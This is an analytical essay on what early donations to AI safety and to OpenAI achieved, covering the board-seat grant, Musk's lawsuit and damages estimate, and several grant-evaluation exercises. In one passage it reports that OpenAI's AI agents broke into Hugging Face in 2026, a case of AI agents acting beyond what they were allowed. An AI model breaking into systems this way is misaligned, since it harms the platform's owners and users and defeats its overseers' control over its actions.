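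Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Open Philanthropy had no lasting right to fill the seat. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board the year he left, and some observers suspect that he recommended her.

In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to remove him, lost their seats. The day after the dismissal, a commenter on the EA Forum had worried that Altman would come back and get rid of the directors who cared most about safety.

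Critics take Altman's return as proof that the board seat achieved little. A defender answered that prediction markets had shown a substantial chance he would not return, and that nobody would call the grant's influence disappointing if he had stayed away. The safeguards in OpenAI's 2019 reorganization gave the board the legal power to dismiss him. But the reorganization also gave employees and investors a financial stake in the company, and the directors had no good response when both groups wanted him back.

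It is unclear how much of this resulted from the grant. The dismissal came more than two years after Karnofsky left, and McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever would have made their own judgments without Open Philanthropy. Toner might have joined the board anyway. The grant probably helped keep people concerned about AI risk on the board until 2023, but that influence then largely disappeared. Another commenter thought Open Philanthropy's real mistake was failing to secure the seat for longer.

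The evidence that would best settle the matter is confidential. Board meetings are private, and Moskovitz was unsure what he could legally reveal. One commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the grant had led to good changes, but that a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from describing them. Outsiders cannot check this secondhand account. Secrecy could be making the grant look worse than it was, if the changes were important, or protecting the people who approved it, if the changes were trivial.

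Former employees were constrained too, because OpenAI had asked people who left to sign agreements not to criticize it. It dropped the practice only after journalists exposed it in 2024. When someone raised the subject with Karnofsky in 2022, he replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used such agreements and that he hadn't signed one. Critics thought a former director responsible for governance should have tried to find out.

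### Karnofsky's own answer

In the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about grants that might do harm, and gave the OpenAI grant as an example. Karnofsky disagreed that it had been harmful overall, but added that he didn't know.

He accepted that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He called the question "highly debatable". He also thought people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, since the grant had given Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions.

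The sentence giving his overall verdict is garbled in the transcript. It can mean that he counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones, or that he thought it was neither among the better nor among the worse, but on either reading he did not regret it.

He seems to have given this answer before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, because he mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried as a billionaire who wanted to do as much good as possible. He would hardly have said that after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed earlier that month. ChatGPT set off much of the race that critics now blame OpenAI for, so we can infer little from his answer about what he would think today.

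Karnofsky also had conflicting interests. Admitting a mistake would have reflected badly on his judgment, but his wife was president of a company that competed with OpenAI. In a July 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that a careful AI company could do a lot of good by paying for safety research and influencing regulation, but could also do great harm by leaving everyone less time to understand the technology. He did not apply this to the OpenAI grant, but it describes the dilemma more fairly than the statement Open Philanthropy published in 2017.

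The $30 million could also have covered 14 years of MIRI's spending at its 2017 level, or more than five grants the size of CHAI's first. But Open Philanthropy did not have to choose among OpenAI, MIRI and CHAI. Karnofsky told Patel he was not even sure what it would do with the money it already had. If good projects were scarcer than money, the grant took much less away from other projects than these comparisons suggest.

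### OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI reorganized again in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing its plans. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and owns a large share of it. By December 2026 the foundation had $167 billion, making it the largest US charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

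The foundation could eventually spend thousands of times what Open Philanthropy gave. But its wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI. That stake is valuable because OpenAI has been so successful at building powerful AI, and critics of the grant see that success as the harm.

The dangers also became less theoretical in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, investigated the breach. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and is supported by Coefficient Giving, the new name for Open Philanthropy. The funder, which once paid a similar sum for a place inside OpenAI, now supports people who examine the company from outside. This doesn't necessarily mean it regrets the earlier grant, since a funder can sensibly want both.

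In September 2026 Christiano, one of the two housemates in Open Philanthropy's disclosures nine years earlier, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could greatly reduce the danger if it acted well, and he said joining was not an endorsement.

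Open Philanthropy had followed much the same strategy in 2017, so Christiano's decision shows that someone who knows OpenAI well still finds it reasonable. It does not show that the grant worked, because he was already at OpenAI before the grant, and his later research and government service are enough to explain the appointment.

Neither Karnofsky nor Moskovitz appears to have published a new verdict since these events. If Christiano's estimates are even roughly right, losing a few months of preparation would do more harm than it seemed in 2017, and a little more caution at OpenAI would do more good. The available evidence still suggests that the money had a small effect. The best evidence about the board seat's effect is still in the private records of Karnofsky's four years on the board.

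## Elon Musk's gifts to OpenAI and the trial over what they produced

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, not much more than Open Philanthropy did, but he started earlier. "I am the reason OpenAI exists," he told an interviewer in 2023, as Fortune (2024) reported. He sued OpenAI in 2024, and his lawyers hired an economist, C. Paul Wazzan, who estimated that up to $109 billion of OpenAI's value had come from Musk.

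According to a court order published by FindLaw, Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. His gifts other than rent total about $25 million, or five quarterly payments. At first he gave through YC.org, a charity that took donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status.

The payments and the rent came to about $23 million a year, and OpenAI spent roughly $32 million in 2017. Musk was therefore covering a large part of its costs until he stopped the quarterly payments that year. OpenAI survived without them, so by then other people could replace his money. That would have been harder in 2016, when OpenAI had just opened. Musk also lent the project his name and helped to recruit Ilya Sutskever, and no other donor could easily have done either.

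### Wazzan's arithmetic

Wazzan multiplied three numbers, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026): the value of OpenAI's business, the nonprofit's share of that business, and the part of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk. He used a valuation of $500 billion from autumn 2025. The nonprofit held 26.2%, and he credited Musk with 50 to 75% of that. At 50%, the result is

$500 billion × 0.262 × 0.5 = $65.5 billion,

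which is exactly the bottom of his range. At 75% the same sum gives $98.3 billion, but the top of his range was $109.4 billion. To reach that he would have needed a stake of about 29% or a valuation of about $557 billion, so he must have changed another number as well as Musk's share.

He then added between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, bringing the total to between $79 billion and $134 billion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026), a post on a blog that follows AI lawsuits, gives both ranges. To calculate the Microsoft amount, he took 26.2% of Microsoft's share of the business and again credited Musk with a portion. The defendants called this double counting, since he had already counted the nonprofit's whole stake.

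The table shows how much the main result depends on Musk's assumed share. The 28% is his portion of the roughly $135 million donated to the nonprofit. The 2% comes from Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who interjected "or 2%" when Musk's lawyer mentioned the range of 50 to 75% at a hearing, The Information reported. The last column uses the $852 billion company valuation that NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reported during the trial, and assumes that the nonprofit's stake stayed the same.

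| Musk's share of the nonprofit's value | Result at $500 billion | Result at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (Wazzan's upper figure) | $98.3 billion | $167.4 billion |
| 50% (Wazzan's lower figure) | $65.5 billion | $111.6 billion |
| 28% (Musk's part of all donations) | $36.7 billion | $62.5 billion |
| 2% (the judge's remark) | $2.6 billion | $4.5 billion |

Even 2% would be about 70 times what Musk gave. The results also grow by 70% between the two columns, although his gifts did not change in those months. If donations alone decided the shares, Open Philanthropy could claim 22% of the nonprofit's value, or $29 billion at the lower valuation.

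### Where the 50 to 75% came from

Wazzan based Musk's share on how much of OpenAI's money had come from Musk before he left the board in 2018 and how much he had helped in other ways. Wazzan also used the stake a 2017 proposal would have given Musk in a for-profit OpenAI, and the stake Musk now holds in his own AI company, xAI.

OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) argues that Wazzan never explained how the four factors combined to give 50 to 75%. It quotes his answers under oath to the defendants' lawyers. When they asked how much of the range came from Musk's donations, he said all of it. When they asked whether Musk's other help therefore counted for nothing, he replied, "All of it is attributed to all of it." He also conceded that you would not find this step of his method in a textbook.

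Two of the factors have little to do with what Musk gave. The 2017 proposal assumed that he would invest $100 million in the new company and become much more involved, but he did neither. His stake in xAI depends on how much he put into it, which Wazzan did not know. Wazzan had listed Musk's holdings in five companies but used only the largest, xAI.

Wazzan also had no figure for what anyone else had contributed, including Sutskever, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the employees and the other donors. He said they would "reside in the piece that's left over". He credited Musk with recruiting Durk Kingma, an early researcher, but did not know who Kingma was. When the lawyers asked whether Sutskever's work or Musk's recruitment of him had been worth more to OpenAI, he could not say.

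In fairness, that last question has no good answer. If Sutskever would not have come without Musk, and OpenAI would have failed without Sutskever, both men can claim credit for the whole result. The Shapley value would divide the credit, but calculating it requires a list of everyone whose help was needed, and Wazzan admitted that he could not name them all.

Wazzan also treated Musk's early donations as more valuable than later ones because they were OpenAI's seed funding. Many AI safety donors hold a similar view, and it is plausible for OpenAI, given how much of the early budget Musk paid. But the defendants complained that Wazzan cited no study or other evidence to support it. When the lawyers asked at what point OpenAI had become established enough for money to matter less, he said only that this was a continuum.

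Wazzan also did not estimate what would have happened if Musk had kept his money, which is a worse problem for anyone who wants to learn from the gifts. If another rich founder would have stepped in, the counterfactual value of the $38 million might be close to zero. If nobody would have, Musk could claim nearly all of OpenAI's value, though so could several other people. Wazzan's share of 50 to 75% is a judgment about how much credit Musk deserves, so it is of little use to a donor choosing where to give next.

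### Why the judge let him testify

At the hearing in March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers also criticized Wazzan's report, calling it weak and saying she did not really find it convincing. She said a jury would understand that he was "pulling these numbers out of the air".

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she still allowed his testimony. She had to decide whether his method was reliable enough for a jury to hear, not whether she agreed with him. In her view, his report explained why each factor was relevant and how together they led to his range, and he had experience funding startups. She gave little weight to the lack of an accepted method because the facts of the case were unusual. If he had picked convenient factors, the jury could take that into account. She also rejected the charge that he had failed to compare Musk with other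 contributors, pointing to passages in his report. She left the double counting until after the trial, but said that Musk could not recover the same money twice.

Legally, he also didn't have to ask what Musk's money had caused. An expert on damages may assume that the defendants did wrong and leave other witnesses to prove that the wrong produced the gains. This division of work makes sense in a trial, but it means that her ruling gives no support to his estimate as an account of what the gifts achieved.

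OpenAI hired Ilya Strebulaev, a Stanford economist, to answer Wazzan. Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that also worked for OpenAI on the case, reported that Strebulaev had written a rebuttal but did not describe his argument. Microsoft hired Jonathan Arnold to rebut the part of the estimate that concerned Microsoft. Both submitted written testimony, but the case ended before they could testify about it in court. According to *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, an analysis by the legal technology company Darrow, OpenAI's legal position was that Musk could recover at most what he had donated. Musk claimed a share in what his donations had helped to build, so the two sides' figures differed by a factor of almost 3,000.

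In January 2026 Musk had asked for this money for himself, and the nonprofit would have had to pay OpenAI's part of it. On April 7, less than three weeks before the trial, he filed *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, which asked the court to return all the gains to the OpenAI charity instead and said he would seek nothing that benefited him personally. This made him look more like a donor defending a charity, but his request no longer matched his expert's figures. Wazzan had testified that the OpenAI gains he calculated all belonged to the nonprofit, so paying them to the nonprofit would have changed nothing.

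### The verdict

The trial began on April 27 and lasted three weeks. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

Musk had three years to claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and he filed the case in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he was too late because it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits. The jury agreed with OpenAI. Its finding was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Wazzan was testifying before her about damages when the verdict arrived.

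The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors, or what Musk's gifts were worth. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive", and it does imply that Musk knew enough to sue years before he did, but it has no bearing on Wazzan's estimate. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he planned to appeal, but it is unclear whether he has. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer.

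### A large endowment

The donations to OpenAI led to an enormous charity, even if nobody can say how much of the credit Musk deserves. Slashdot put the OpenAI Foundation's wealth at $167 billion, more than 1,200 times everything its donors gave. A quarter of $852 billion would be about $213 billion, so the two figures probably come from different dates or methods. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose* mentions that Musk once made an unsolicited bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit arm.

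Musk's lawyers argued that the public should have had much more. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. In his closing argument, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), he said that a robber who takes $1 million from a bank cannot defend himself by pointing to the $100 million he left behind.

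John Coates, another of OpenAI's experts, replied that without outside investors the nonprofit would have owned more of a much smaller business. He preferred 30% of $200 billion, according to live trial coverage in techyes' *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026). His financial point is hard to dispute. To do better by owning all of OpenAI, the nonprofit would have needed it to become worth more than $167 billion on donations alone, and those had totaled about $135 million.

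The nonprofit could have taken investors' money on terms that left it with a larger share. Each extra 1% would have been worth $8.5 billion at the company's valuation during the trial. Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Molo asked him why he had not given most of it to the foundation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). A company has to pay its founders and staff enough to keep them, but nobody showed that keeping Brockman required paying him nearly a fifth of what the foundation now has.

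The endowment is also only a means of doing good. Molo told the jury that the foundation had hired its first employees a month before the trial, and that it now mainly made grants instead of doing AI research. He was arguing against OpenAI, but if he was right about the hiring, the foundation has had staff to choose its grants only since the spring of 2026. Those grants are too recent for anyone to know what they have achieved. How much the foundation can spend also depends on the price of OpenAI's shares.

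### Money and safety

Musk's early gifts were supposed to make AI safer and spread its benefits widely. The endowment could do a great deal to spread the benefits, but the trial was badly suited to settle whether the gifts made AI safer.

Musk's expert witness on AI safety was Stuart Russell. Musk's gift to FLI had helped fund Russell's research years earlier. The US District Court for the Northern District of California let Russell testify that AI carried serious risks and that companies had strong incentives to build it anyway. But the court excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, partly because he had cited other people's estimates of the chance of extinction without adopting them. Russell had also offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices. The jury could have found that OpenAI broke its promises without learning whether the company had made the world safer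 or more dangerous.

Rose Chan Loui of UCLA asked the hosts of a Chicago Booth podcast whether philanthropy should take its share of the money and go, or hold out for the original purpose. The value of the money can be roughly compared with OpenAI's possible effect on the risk of human extinction. If good charities can save a life for $5,000, and could spend $167 billion without that cost rising, the foundation could save about 33 million people, or 0.4% of the world's population. A donor who believed that OpenAI had raised the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points would think this cancelled all of that good, even without counting future generations. If the donor instead believed that OpenAI had lowered the chance by the same amount, they would see the endowment as only half of what the early gifts had achieved.

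## Three attempts to measure the results of past grants

Wazzan estimated the monetary value of one donor's share of one organization, but a donor who wants to know which kinds of gifts work needs to compare many. Nuño Sempere, who researches ways to estimate the value of charitable projects, graded 23 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021. In 2022 he asked six researchers to value nine grants from Open Philanthropy. In 2020, Open Philanthropy had surveyed 217 people about what led them into their work.

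Sempere examined only grants made in 2018 or 2019. The survey is more relevant to the earliest gifts because its questions covered things those gifts had helped pay for, such as FHI and Yudkowsky's writing.

### Twenty-three small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants to reduce large-scale risks. In its first two rounds, Nick Beckstead gave mostly to established organizations. A new team that included Oliver Habryka, who also ran LessWrong, then made more grants and riskier ones. Some commenters harshly criticized the team's choices at the time.

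In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere graded the new team's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He worked alone and relied on public information, mainly brief searches of Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of grants | Share of money |
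|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, and six had too little information to judge. The success rate was 48% if all six failed and 74% (17 of 23) if all six succeeded. The range widens to between 41% and 76% when grants are weighted by size, because those six averaged about $48,000 and the others about $30,000.

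Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than the rate in his table if success means meeting expectations. He did not explain the figure, but he may have been counting only the six grants that beat expectations, or 35% of the 17 he could judge. He found the rate disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving.

He first assumed that grantees who had left no trace online had failed. He then followed up on some of them and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The lower bound of 48% is therefore probably too pessimistic, although the grantees who produced work did not necessarily meet expectations.

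Even an exact success rate would be weak evidence of whether the fund spent its money well, because one large success can outweigh many failures. The table also has no row for grants that did harm.

### The cost of a view

Sempere kept most of his assessments private, because a bad review might hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk. He published two as examples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment.

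Before the grant, Miles's videos had about 20,000 views each. The nine he made in the next two years had 963,000 views in total, an average of 107,000 each, at about 4 cents of grant money per view. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents, assuming that Miles would need a grant of this size every year. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on the website Patreon, and probably something from advertising, so the fund was not responsible for all of the results. Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap.

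The cost per view depends on what Miles would have done without the money. He already had an audience and some income. If he would have made six of the nine videos anyway, the grant added only three, and each extra view cost about 12 cents. Sempere rated the grant "more successful than expected", but he said its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change. He had no evidence on that, so his rating mostly reflects the size of the audience.

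His other example was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community center in Moscow. He graded the grant "as successful as expected", relying largely on Matyuhin's own report that the money had kept the center open until 2020.

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Sempere reported two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones in his earlier review. Changing two grades would be enough to move the lower bound by nine percentage points. He also found significant errors in at least three of the ten assessments in another of his reviews.

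He observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better than the others, which is useful to donors even if some of his grades are wrong. This suggests waiting to fund people until they have shown what they can do. But people with a track record are more likely to continue without a grant, so a fund that follows this rule may raise its success rate while lowering its counterfactual value. In 2000, a donor following this rule would have had hardly anyone in AI safety to fund.

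### Six researchers value nine grants

For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere chose grants ranging from $100,000 for AI Impacts to $1,145,000 for safety research at UC Berkeley. They included $150,000 to MIRI for a program to retrain people in AI safety. He recruited six friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, and each spent two or three hours on the task.

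He asked them to estimate, in hindsight, the counterfactual value of each grant relative to the others. They could compare grants directly, without first estimating how much each had reduced the risk of extinction. For example, they could say that one grant was three to ten times as valuable as another, meaning they were 90% confident that the true ratio lay in that range.

The researchers made their first estimates with an app that showed them two grants at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs so that nobody could rank the grants in a circle, but the sizes could still conflict. Suppose a researcher says that grant B is 25 times as valuable as grant A. Her other answers imply that it is 60 times as valuable by one route (3 × 2 × 10) and 20 times by another (5 × 4). The app's method takes the geometric mean, an average suited to ratios:

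(25 × 60 × 20)^(1/3) ≈ 31.

The researchers then valued the same grants using a tree of comparisons. They sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with one reference grant in its group, and then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. For example, if a grant is worth half its reference grant, which is worth a fifth of a Christiano year, then the grant is worth a tenth of a Christiano year. One participant guessed that such a year reduces existential risk by 0.03%, which would make this grant worth a 0.003% reduction.

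Five of the six researchers used both methods, which gave 45 pairs of estimates, each by one person for one grant. Two reasonable 90% ranges from the same person should nearly always overlap, but in 19 of the 45 pairs they did not, so people evidently formed quite different opinions under the two methods. The most consistent researcher's ranges failed to overlap for one grant out of nine, and the least consistent researcher's for six.

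An earlier test of the app had given some warning of this. In the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers valued 15 pieces of research. At least four of them also took part in the later experiment. They put the pieces in roughly the same order but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. One researcher valued the best piece at about 100,000 times the worst, and another at more than a trillion times. One chain of Misha Yagudin's comparisons implied that a certain piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33. These researchers might be able to tell a donor which of two grants was better, but not how much better it was.

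### One grant with most of the value

After seeing their two sets of estimates side by side, the researchers gave best guesses, which Sempere scaled so that each person's values added up to 100. One researcher gave 71 points to a $429,770 grant to Oxford for research by Allan Dafoe's governance group at FHI on the global politics of AI. He gave 21 points to a scholarship grant for two students, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, and about 8 to the other seven grants combined.

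The Oxford grant received about a tenth of the money, so on this ranking it did roughly 20 times as much good per dollar as the other grants together. Many of the other researchers also credited a single grant with most of the value. They thought several grants were close to worthless and disagreed about whether some had done harm.

About a month later, the researchers discussed the grants for an hour and then made new estimates. All six of their final ranges for the Oxford grant include the values from 48 to 54. But the widest, from 0.1 to 1,000, would overlap with almost any other range, and another starts at −16, which allows for the grant having been harmful.

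The researchers may have agreed because they shared what they knew, or because it is uncomfortable to disagree with friends. Sempere considered their agreement a weak sign of accuracy and suggested checking their estimates against those of a separate group. He had given the participants a briefing with some of his own opinions, and later thought he should have kept to facts. One researcher did not attend the discussion and only read the notes.

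Even if participants knew which project was most valuable, they would still have to estimate how much of that work depended on the grant. Without that grant, FHI might have paid for some of Dafoe's research from Open Philanthropy's much larger 2018 grant. The instructions told participants to allow for other funding, but participants had little evidence about what FHI would have done.

The exercise took 20 to 40 hours of people's time, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere estimated that one or two people working full-time could cover every grant made by effective altruists in a year. If that is right, the work required does not explain why so few funders have done this. But for important decisions, he recommended a slower method that spells out how a grant is supposed to do good.

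### A corrected estimate for the governance center

Sempere tried that method on the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Dafoe's group. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030. If so, he thought there was a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and in that case a 90% chance that DeepMind would do it. He then supposed that the center had raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. These figures multiply to

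0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 0.16%.

Sempere printed 0.081%, exactly half as much. He seems to have also multiplied by the original 50%, which the rise of five percentage points already takes into account.

He then replaced the single figures with ranges. He gave the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030 as 1% to 30%, for example, and the center's effect as 0.1 to 10 percentage points. He reported a result of 0.52%, and once wrote 0.72%. But the averages of the ranges he printed are about 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6 percentage points, which multiply to

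0.09 × 0.25 × 0.89 × 0.026 ≈ 0.00052, or 0.052%.

He appears to have misplaced the decimal point. The corrected figure is about a third of the corrected first estimate, though he thought using ranges had raised the estimate sixfold. Most of the drop comes from the center's effect, which averages 2.6 points in this version instead of 5.

Neither mistake changes his conclusion that the center was an outstanding opportunity. He used another researcher's suggestion that donors should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01% reduction in existential risk. At those prices, a 0.052% reduction is worth between $520 million and $5.2 billion. Even the lower figure is more than 1,000 times the 2018 grant, although that grant paid for only part of the center's work.

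The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumed effect of five percentage points. Sempere chose that figure mainly because Dafoe had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere called this method very crude and thought a better figure might be less than half a point or more than five. DeepMind might have hired Dafoe, or someone with similar views, even if the center had never existed.

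A simple model at least shows readers which number to question. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere examined a model used by ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The model gave about 95% confidence that the next dollar would do more good at ALLFED than in AI safety. When he put in his own figures, the confidence fell to about 50%.

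In the same review, Sempere used no model to assess the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had helped to start with £60,000. He skimmed its researchers' work and sorted them by whether they shared his priorities and were productive. About five did and were, about 14 did not meet this standard, and he was unsure about four. Commenters called this assessment "almost unfairly subjective", and someone with other priorities could reach the opposite verdict on Tallinn's gift from the same publications.

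### Open Philanthropy's survey

From September to November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who were doing or considering longtermist work what had influenced them. Many worked on AI, but others worked on biosecurity or on recruiting people to effective altruism, and a good number had not yet decided.

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take its survey, and 217 replied. Its advisers had recommended people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. The guideline was that an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person in the field. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021) reports that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one.

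The survey usually took two or three hours, and Open Philanthropy paid respondents $200 to complete it. They chose the four factors since their teenage years that had most increased the good they expected to do. They compared themselves with people of similar ability and background, so going to university did not count if most of their peers had gone too. Just under half of the 867 answers had a clear link to effective altruism or related ideas, while others were personal, such as "my mom".

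Respondents then rated 34 named influences, including organizations, books, blogs and discussion groups. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 point if it had slightly helped someone do good, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot. It subtracted the same amounts for influences that had hindered them. If someone chose both "slightly hindered" and "helped", the influence got the average, (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers only three times.

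Open Philanthropy and its advisers also weighted each respondent by how valuable they expected the person's career to be. One respondent with a weight of 100 who said an organization helped would count as much as 20 respondents with a weight of 5 who said the same. The weights made a large difference to OpenAI's score, because its employees tended to have high weights and to speak well of their employer.

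Besides the points, Open Philanthropy counted how often respondents named something among their four main factors, how often they mentioned it anywhere in their open answers, and how often they put it among their top three influences. It published scores only for the top ten on each measure because it worried that low scores would give people an unfairly bad impression. It also sorted the strongest performers into two tiers. The table shows results for the best-known recipients of early gifts and for Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing.

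| Influence | Tier | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | First | Fifth by number of people who named it as a main factor, with fewer than 16 of the 217 |
| Bostrom's works, of which *Superintelligence* is the best known | First | First introduced fewer people to these ideas than school and university classes did (4%) |
| Yudkowsky's works | First | Counted separately from LessWrong and MIRI |
| LessWrong | Second | Scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others |
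| MIRI | Neither | Shared the credit equally with another nonprofit for the programs they ran together |

The first tier also included the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the works of the philosopher Peter Singer.

The tiers divide credit by name, which doesn't match who paid for the work. The Singularity Institute (later MIRI) was paying Yudkowsky when he wrote the Sequences and started LessWrong, so its early donors deserve part of the credit for both, on top of MIRI's own score. The donors who freed Bostrom to write *Superintelligence* also deserve some of the credit for it.

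The results also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw a list of influences, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of their own. The survey was not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded many people in the field, and it advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking. Leaders of MIRI and FHI had commented on the survey's design, and some of the advisers who chose respondents worked for organizations on the list.

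### People the survey missed

Open Philanthropy surveyed people who had stayed in this work. Rose describes their answers in *Introduction & Takeaways* as mainly "success stories". Open Philanthropy learned very little from the survey about people who had started towards this work and turned away, or who might have started under other conditions.

Suppose a website draws 20 people into the field and puts off 30 others who would have joined. A survey of people in the field could find all 20 but none of the 30, so the website would look clearly beneficial even though it had left the field with ten fewer people.

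This problem may matter more for LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing than for most other influences. Respondents more often felt negatively about things linked to the rationalist community, which grew up around both, and more often said those things had hindered them. There were exceptions, and some of these influences still did a lot of good overall. But if they annoyed even people who stayed, they may well have driven others away.

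The survey also missed many of the people the earliest gifts reached first. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what had worked recently, so it looked mainly for people whose promise its advisers had recognized since mid-2017. That rule would normally exclude Tallinn, Shulman and Christiano, who were already well known. According to Open Philanthropy, the median respondent first encountered these ideas in 2015, and most of the effects respondents described probably happened between 2015 and 2018. This timing favors *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, much more than the Singularity Summit.

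Early donors can still learn something from the survey's results. Yudkowsky finished his main series of posts in 2009, and his writing was still among the strongest influences on people who entered the field years later. Few donors can point to an effect that lasted so long. But the survey could not show whether those people would have come to AI safety without his writing.

### How concentrated was the value?

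The results of the survey and the 2022 experiment seem to conflict on whether a few projects produce most of the good. One grant could account for 71% of the value in the experiment, while no influence in the survey received as much as 10% of the points. The top influence in the survey received about 40 times as many points as the bottom one. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts to bring people into the field were more than 100 times as effective as others. After seeing the results, it leaned towards smaller differences.

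Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A book that transformed someone's life could earn at most ten times as many points from that person as a talk that slightly helped, even if it mattered a thousand times more. The counts of main factors and mentions compress differences even more, because each answer counts the same before weighting. The experiment allowed any ratio, so it could record large differences between grants as well as wild guesses.

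The survey and the experiment also measured different things. An influence that reaches many people can have a steady effect, while the value of one research grant may depend on a single unlikely success. The early gifts funded both kinds of work. If the experiment is the better guide, leaving out one success, such as *Superintelligence*, could reverse the verdict on a whole group of donors. The verdict depends less on any one success if the survey is the better guide.

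### What each point cost

The survey did not adjust its tiers for cost, but Open Philanthropy later made some rough calculations. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, published a few of them in its 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. By these estimates, LessWrong under the team that took over around 2017 cost $46 per weighted point, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. A summer program called SPARC did best, at $9, but mostly because volunteers ran it and the calculation did not include the value of their time.

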